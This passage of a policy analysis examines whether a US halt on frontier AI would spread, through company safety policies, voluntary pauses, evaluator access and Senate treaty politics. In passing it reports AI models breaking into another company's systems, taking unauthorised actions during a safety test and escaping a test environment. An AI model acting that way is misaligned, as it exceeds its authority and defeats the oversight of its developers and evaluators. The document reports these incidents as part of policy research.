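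The best evidence for this reply is American restraint on landmines, which lasted for decades even though the United States never joined the ban. But many of its closest allies had joined, which gave it practical reasons to stay close to the rules. China would probably have fewer such reasons, because it has few formal allies and is trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. Its scientists may not restrain it either. Soviet scientists worked on biological weapons despite the 1972 ban, and many Chinese technologists seem to distrust American AI companies more than they fear AI.

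### Whether there is time

Norms can spread much faster now than women's suffrage did, but probably not fast enough for a government that halts first and then waits. Countries signed the landmine ban in Ottawa about five years after the American export moratorium. The anti-satellite pledge reached a General Assembly vote in less than eight months. With an American lead of six to nine months, an AI halt that spread as fast as the anti-satellite pledge would win a non-binding vote, over China's objections, at about the time the lead ran out.

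Much of the work of building a norm could be done before an American halt. Axworthy could set a 14-month deadline for the landmine treaty because campaigners had spent years building support and several countries had already acted alone. Governments that are not in the AI race could pass laws against superintelligence now, giving up little, and press others to follow. An American halt would then be more likely to establish the norm than if it came first.

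The norm would also have to hold when breaking it seemed most valuable. The Ottawa Convention requires six months' notice before a country can leave, and all five departing states gave it. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, a government that thought its rival was six months from superintelligence would have little reason to wait out the notice period.

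## What AI companies' voluntary commitments show about restraint spreading

No government has yet tried to spread AI restraint by example, but Anthropic has been trying to do so with other AI companies since 2023. Its competitors have readily copied its documents, though they have been much slower to copy anything that would delay their next model.

### Twelve policies

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company defined dangerous levels of capability and promised to pause training if a model reached one before the right safeguards were ready. OpenAI published a similar document, the Preparedness Framework, that December. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

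Later that month, 16 companies made joint commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety policy with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published policies. By that count, 8 of the 20 signatories still had no policy ten months after the deadline.

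Three of the 20 are Chinese (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), and none of them was among the 12. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. These include some of the same measures, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, but no threshold at which a company would have to stop. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further by helping to write a risk framework with red lines.

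Governments helped cause much of this. Britain asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and companies made the Seoul commitments to governments. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic gave the others a format to copy, but many would probably have published something anyway.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

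Most of the leading policies also let the company relax if its competitors are less careful.

| Date | Company | What the policy allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Weaker safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Treating some safeguards as advice to the whole industry, since they achieve little unless others adopt them |
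| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adjusted requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Continuing to train where the old policy required a pause |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. Before making an adjustment, it would confirm that the risk had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

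Anthropic's 2026 revision was the largest retreat. Until then, the company was committed to pausing if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new policy's rationale that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong safeguards could produce "a world that is less safe".

Anthropic retained a narrower promise. If it is ahead of its competitors, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a lead. A country with the same rule would never fall behind by restraining itself. But its rival could end the restraint by catching up, so the rule gives the rival no reason to slow down.

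The other clauses are also weak bargaining tools. Each company decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, and Schelling advised against this kind of discretion. None of the clauses commits a company to adopt stricter limits if its competitors do.

### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI's policy slowed the company down despite its escape clause. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. The policy therefore required the company to slow work on Astra until better safeguards were in place.

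Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the consequences of this and a separate security incident. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks.

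Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) described the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers.

Each company had its own reason to pause and would probably have done so even if the other had not, although imitation is possible. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Staff at both companies had also signed a joint letter on pacing AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Fortune that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

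### Evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic's promise in September to admit outside evaluators is a clearer case of imitation. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would admit evaluators too. Within a week, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also called for embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed their statements. It asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and never take payment that depends on their findings.

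On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and a committee of independent directors oversees everyone involved.

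The accord creates no legal requirements, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the step and thought the assessors were good choices, but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

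The accord brought in companies that might not otherwise have followed Anthropic, but it also gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet. The same could happen between countries. If the United States halted and then signed a weak joint declaration with China, Beijing could point to the declaration when asked to match the halt.

Even giving assessors full access may not slow companies down. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

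### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety and security work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it had held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would initially require every frontier company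 to wait 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, Anthropic gave up 12% to 23% of the American lead if the delay set it back the full six weeks.

The AI Futures Project thinks it cost far less. The table gives the median estimates that Lifland published the next day.

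| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI accelerates its own development | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

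The six-week delay has so little effect in this model because Anthropic's other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use whatever it has learned since November. A waiting period applies to each new AI model, so the lost time adds up. Lifland thinks the 2–3 day figure is slightly too low, and the other estimates are very uncertain.

Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would make up some of the lost time, but "far from all" of it. He and Lifland may both be right, since Amodei was describing the schedule for one model and Lifland was describing when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland's measure matters more for a treaty, because a rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know how much of its lead Anthropic had given up, rather than when a training run began.

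The announcement came a few weeks after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks, it would make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before the speed-up.

Investors did not seem to expect a large loss from the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had been listed for less than two weeks and the shares could have risen for other reasons, but one would not expect them to rise if the delay were a very costly signal.

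Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave anything up. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its compute to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. METR's team might be able to settle the question, which is a good argument for admitting evaluators before announcing a delay.

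### What OpenAI offered in return

OpenAI responded the same day with an essay, but no delay of its own. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and each company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

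OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Such a score would be easier to check than a promise of "pacing". But the essay did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It argued that rules should be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and said that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". This was another pause that followed an accident, in which an AI agent escaped its test environment.

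| What Anthropic did | What others had done by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Published a safety policy | 11 other companies had published one by December 2025 |
| Admitted evaluators with employee-like access | OpenAI promised the same, but its first agreements gave less access |
| Paused some training in the summer | OpenAI paused some training too, after its own incident |
| Delayed its next pretraining run without an incident | No company had announced a matching delay |
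| Began a trial 14-day wait | No company had announced a matching wait |

The last two rows are the best test of whether costly restraint spreads, because Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay. But a few days is too short for a fair test. If Google or OpenAI announces a waiting period in the next few months without an accident of its own, that would be much better evidence of spread than the policies of 2023 and 2024.

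### The race to the top

Amodei expects good practices to spread through what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that once a few recruits do, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. A company may therefore adopt a safety measure to keep its engineers or its reputation, even if its leaders do not share Anthropic's fears.

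This is plausible, but Amodei gives no figures, and he is describing the success of his own strategy. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises a further doubt about the recruits. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices, so other companies may overestimate how much engineers care about those practices.

The mechanism also depends on how much a company would give up by copying a safety measure. A company that refuses to admit evaluators might lose some recruits and gain little. If it refuses to delay its next model, it might lose the same recruits, but it would gain several weeks on Anthropic and perhaps some of Anthropic's customers. The competition that spreads undemanding safety measures can therefore discourage companies from adopting more demanding ones.

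Amodei admits that his "race to the top" strategy works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz puts this more strongly, arguing that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. A company that halted would stop speeding up the field, but as its models fell behind, recruits and customers would have less reason to choose it, and competitors would have less reason to copy it.

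In *Coordinated Pausing*, researchers proposed a more reliable way to spread costly limits. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
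- The law requires the tests and the pauses.

The pauses of 2026 were voluntary decisions by individual companies. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle act as a shared auditor. But neither company has promised to pause based on what METR finds at the other, and Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

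### From companies to rival states

Much of this would not work between the United States and China. An engineer in San Francisco can choose Anthropic over OpenAI, but few people can choose between an American laboratory and a Chinese one. Anthropic does not sell its models to Chinese-owned companies, so a Chinese developer loses no customers to it by being less careful. The Chinese state media that attacked Amodei's proposals are also unlikely to press Chinese companies to copy them.

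American companies also share a government. Trump could bring six competitors together to sign an accord, and Congress could turn it into law if they ignored it. Nobody has that power over both the American and Chinese governments. American courts still protect a company from its competitors when it falls behind and loses money. A government that falls behind may fear for its country's security, so it has more reason than a company to refuse a burdensome limit that a rival has adopted.

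States have some advantages over companies. Antitrust law does not stop states from agreeing to slow down together, and they can bind every developer in their territory.

AI companies in different countries may be more likely to slow down because they face the same problems than because they imitate each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the same summer, without agreeing to, because their models had behaved in alarming ways. Chinese companies might react similarly if their own models did the same. An American halt would not cause such incidents in China, but Chinese developers would learn what to look for in their models from detailed reports of the American incidents, which American companies could publish without halting.

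## How restraint at home changes what a legislature will ratify

An AI company can slow down without a legislature's approval, but a formal treaty with China would need the votes of two-thirds of the US senators present. If all 100 voted, 34 could block it. An American halt beforehand could make those senators more eager to bind China, or less willing to give China anything more.

### Bargaining at two tables

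*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, ministries, companies and voters at another. Putnam defines a country's win-set as all the agreements that the people at the second table would accept. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Ratifiers have to choose between the deal on offer and no deal, so they accept more when the no-deal outcome looks worse.

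Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and President Carter agreed to let American oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, a faction already wanted what the other countries were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. American officials sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press them harder on oil.

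This counts against halting first. A president who wanted a halt could use Chinese concessions to win over doubters at home, but would have none to show them if the halt came before the talks. Still, the two sides of a deal don't have to act at the same time. Germany and Japan irreversibly enacted their parts of the Bonn deal more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, and he kept his promise anyway.

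A narrow win-set, meaning a small range of deals the legislature would ratify, makes a deal less likely but can improve its terms for that country. Schelling noted that negotiators can refuse concessions more credibly when the law limits what they may offer, an idea now called the Schelling conjecture. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Meunier and her co-authors use the same idea to explain why the European Union has often succeeded in trade talks with the United States.

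Later models show when the conjecture fails. Tarar's *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (2001) considers talks in which both negotiators need approval at home. If one faces a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the first gets a better deal than if neither faced any. But if the negotiators lack full information, the opposite can happen. *In the shadow of elections* (2023) models how elections affect bargaining. In its model, hawks have a bargaining advantage, but it can lead them to reject deals that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases to accept worse deals than doves would.

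### A halt and the swing senators

Suppose a treaty would halt AI development in both countries, and the only open question is how much access to American chips China gets, on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 100 senators, 55 would accept up to 60, another 20 would accept up to 40, and 25 would reject any treaty. Ratification takes 67 votes, so the treaty needs at least 12 of the 20 swing senators and can allow access of at most 40. If China insists on at least 30, the two governments can settle anywhere between 30 and 40. If a simple majority were enough, China could push for as much as 60.

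Now suppose the United States halts first, under a law that would stay in force without a treaty. China does better than before if the talks fail, so it raises its minimum to 45. If the swing senators will still concede no more than 40, there is no treaty.

The halt might make swing senators more willing to make concessions to China. American companies that can no longer train stronger models would want their Chinese rivals to face the same rule, and could lobby for the treaty. Without it, China would keep advancing while the United States did not. But the halt might also make the senators less willing to concede, if their voters felt that they had already made a sacrifice, had got nothing in return, and were now being asked to give China chips as well.

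| Situation | Least China accepts | Most that 67 senators accept | Possible treaties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No halt yet | 30 | 40 | 30 to 40 |
| Halt, senators unmoved | 45 | 40 | None |
| Halt, companies want rivals bound | 45 | 55 | 45 to 55 |
| Halt, voters feel they have paid | 45 | 20 | None |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a halt has to increase Senate support for a treaty just to offset the larger concessions China would demand. Even in the favourable case, the United States concedes more than it would have before the halt.

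The favourable case also assumes that the halt would stay in place if talks failed. If companies thought they could get the law repealed, they might lobby for that instead of a treaty. A halt that is easy to reverse therefore does less to win votes for ratification, even though it protects the leader's bargaining position abroad.

### How DuPont came to support a treaty

Something like the favourable case happened with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators. In March 1978, the United States banned most uses of CFCs as aerosol propellants to protect the ozone layer. The governments of DuPont's main European competitors rejected that approach. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, cite an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because the United States acted alone.

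DuPont, which had more than half of American capacity, helped organise an industry group to resist the wider limits that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980, and it did not ask for a treaty. Regulatory pressure eased under President Reagan, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. It changed its position only in 1986, after British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole and people in the industry came to think that strict American rules were inevitable.

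That September, DuPont endorsed international limits. A year later, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, committing to halve their production and imports of certain CFCs, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The Senate approved the protocol 83–0 in March 1988.

The threat of more rules at home seems to have mattered more than the ban, since DuPont did not change its position until eight years after the ban. The company preferred a treaty that also bound its competitors over stricter rules that bound only American firms. Greenpeace (1997) quotes DuPont's 1987 testimony to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

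DuPont also expected to profit. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, but customers would not switch unless governments forced them to. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted to exploit it, much as Chinese commentators suspect the motives of American AI companies.

Like DuPont under American limits on CFCs, AI companies under an American halt would have reason to want their rivals bound too, but they would have no obvious substitute to sell. They might also disagree about the halt, since a company with a popular model could keep earning money from it for some time, while one still catching up would probably prefer repeal.

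### The Senate and the Kyoto Protocol

The US Senate stated its terms for a climate treaty before negotiators had finished it. On 25 July 1997, it voted 95–0 for a non-binding resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. Under the resolution, as summarised in Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*, the United States should not sign a climate agreement that seriously harmed its economy, or one that set new limits for developed countries but not for developing ones in the same period.

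In the Senate's 1997 debate over the draft climate treaty, Senator Chuck Hagel objected that it exempted 130 countries, including China, and warned that industries would move to those countries. He also said that American credibility suffers when a president negotiates a treaty with "no hope of ratification" (Congressional Record, *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 1997).

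By the Schelling conjecture, a unanimous Senate should have strengthened the American negotiators. President Clinton repeated the Senate's demand in October, pledging to accept no binding obligations unless key developing nations "meaningfully participate", a phrase that the Wisconsin Legislature later quoted. *Global Climate Change* (Congressional Record, 1998) notes that several senators travelled to Kyoto with the delegation. But the Kyoto Protocol set no new limits for developing countries, and Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. The narrow American win-set did not secure the concession, and it kept the United States out of the treaty.

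Clinton had also said the country could not wait for a ratified treaty before acting. A senator objected that this "flies in the face of the Constitution", according to the Congressional Record. A president who halted AI by executive order might offend senators in the same way, including some who would have supported a treaty.

American CFC makers already faced limits that their foreign rivals did not, so the Montreal Protocol reduced their competitive disadvantage, whereas the Kyoto Protocol would have created a disadvantage for American companies. An AI treaty that followed an American halt would be more like Montreal in this respect. But a halt to frontier AI would cost far more than giving up CFCs, which were a billion-dollar-a-year product with substitutes in development.

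Nuclear testing shows that a long halt may not persuade the Senate to approve a treaty. The United States stopped testing in 1992, but in 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Opponents doubted that the ban could be verified and that the country could maintain its weapons indefinitely without tests. A senator could also accept the halt but oppose the treaty, because the United States was free to end the halt.

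### Would voters accept going first?

The best evidence on whether voters resent acting alone comes from surveys about climate policy. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) analysed a 2009 poll in the United States and 12 European countries. Respondents said whether they wanted to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average, 79% chose to do as much as possible, compared with 76% in the United States.

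Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 Americans what their country should do if others burned more fossil fuel, less, or the same amount. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts, and over 70 if they made large ones. It did not fall if other countries burned more. The respondents came from an online service and more than half were Democrats, so they may not represent Americans as a whole.

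*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) tested how more than 10,000 people in large emitting countries, including the United States and China, responded to foreign climate pledges. Conditional pledges did not make people want deeper cuts at home, while unconditional pledges did so slightly, and only if they went further than the respondent already wanted to go. This is some evidence for going first rather than offering a deal, at least as a way to influence the public abroad.

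Domestic support for a policy is higher when other countries adopt it too. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022) reports a survey of 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax. Among respondents given no information about how well the tax would work, 53% approved of it if their country acted alone and 59% if other major economies acted too. That six-point difference is modest, but it could decide a close vote.

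Support for acting alone can also shrink once opponents make their case. *Citizens Support Unilateral Climate Action* (Takemura, 2015) reports a survey of about 1,200 people each in the United States and India. Telling Americans that their country produced only a fifth of emissions, and so could not solve the problem alone, cut their support for unilateral action from 72% to 60%.

An AI halt would probably lose more support than that. A country that burns less coal gets cleaner air whatever others do, and has little reason to fear that a rival will use coal to dominate it. Opponents of an AI halt would talk about China constantly. General polls on AI do not show how many Americans would support a halt that China had not joined. Gallup, for example, found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

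### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will still be short of 67 senators, so a treaty would need Republican votes.

A treaty would also need the president's support. Only the president can negotiate one and submit it to the Senate, and Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, rejects a slowdown. Congress could pass a halt itself, but overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which is harder than ratifying a treaty. If Trump changed his mind, he could probably win over Republican senators who would never follow a Democrat.

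A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by asking both houses to approve an agreement by simple majority, as they usually do for trade deals. After Congress refused to carry out part of an earlier trade agreement, it passed a 1974 law that promised negotiators a yes-or-no vote without amendments. An AI agreement would need similar rules, because otherwise opponents could filibuster it and stopping them would take 60 votes. In the example, the swing senators would then keep their veto and the limit would stay at 40.

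Or the president could sign an executive agreement without any vote, but the next president could cancel it just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. China would offer less for a promise that might last only until the next election. Both alternatives would also weaken the American negotiators' best excuse for refusing concessions.

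AI companies would lobby Congress however the agreement was submitted, but not all on the same side. Anthropic wants a law that makes companies wait before using new models for AI research. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. The industry sometimes loses, as in July 2025, when many technology companies supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws and the Senate voted 99–1 to drop it.

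Putnam advises aiming concessions at the people whose votes might change. Carter offered wavering senators public works projects to get the Panama Canal treaty ratified. If the swing senators on an AI treaty came from farming states, a Chinese promise to buy soybeans might similarly do more to get it ratified than a larger concession elsewhere.

If the United States halted through a law that 67 senators had voted for, China would have good evidence that a treaty could pass. China would learn nothing about the Senate from an executive order. Congress could also follow Byrd and Hagel's example and declare in advance, without halting anything, that it would support a treaty with equal limits and inspections in both countries. Putnam thinks negotiators do best when the other side believes that the proposed deal will pass but that one slightly less favourable to the negotiators' own country would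 not.

### China's ratifiers

Xi Jinping faces no comparable vote. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies treaties, but the Communist Party controls it. Putnam considers such control a disadvantage in bargaining, because diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot claim as credibly that domestic politics rules out a bad deal. China can still use the legislature to justify delay. It signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and has never ratified it.

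Xi may also need more support than the formal rules suggest. Putnam's definition of a ratifier includes anyone whose cooperation a deal requires, and he notes that Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. China's armed forces, security services and industrial ministries could obstruct inspections without voting on them. Outsiders know little about what these bodies think of an AI slowdown, and Putnam found that governments often misjudge even their allies' domestic politics.

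Public opinion constrains Chinese leaders more loosely, and the evidence on it is indirect. The survey experiment in *Unilateral or reciprocal climate policy?* found strong support in China for climate action that did not depend on other countries. But Steinberg and Tan (2023) ran three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021, and argue in *Public responses to foreign protectionism* that one country's protectionism can turn the public in the target country against free trade in general. American chip controls might likewise make Chinese people warier of agreements on technology.

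The difference between the two systems helps the United States get better terms but makes its promises harder to trust. When an American negotiator says that the Senate will accept no further concessions, a Chinese negotiator can reply that it may reject even the current terms, and ask for extra compensation for that risk. Putnam notes that a government has an incentive to exaggerate such doubts. An American halt already written into law would reduce the risk for China because it would remain in force if the Senate rejected the treaty, but for the same reason China would need the treaty less.
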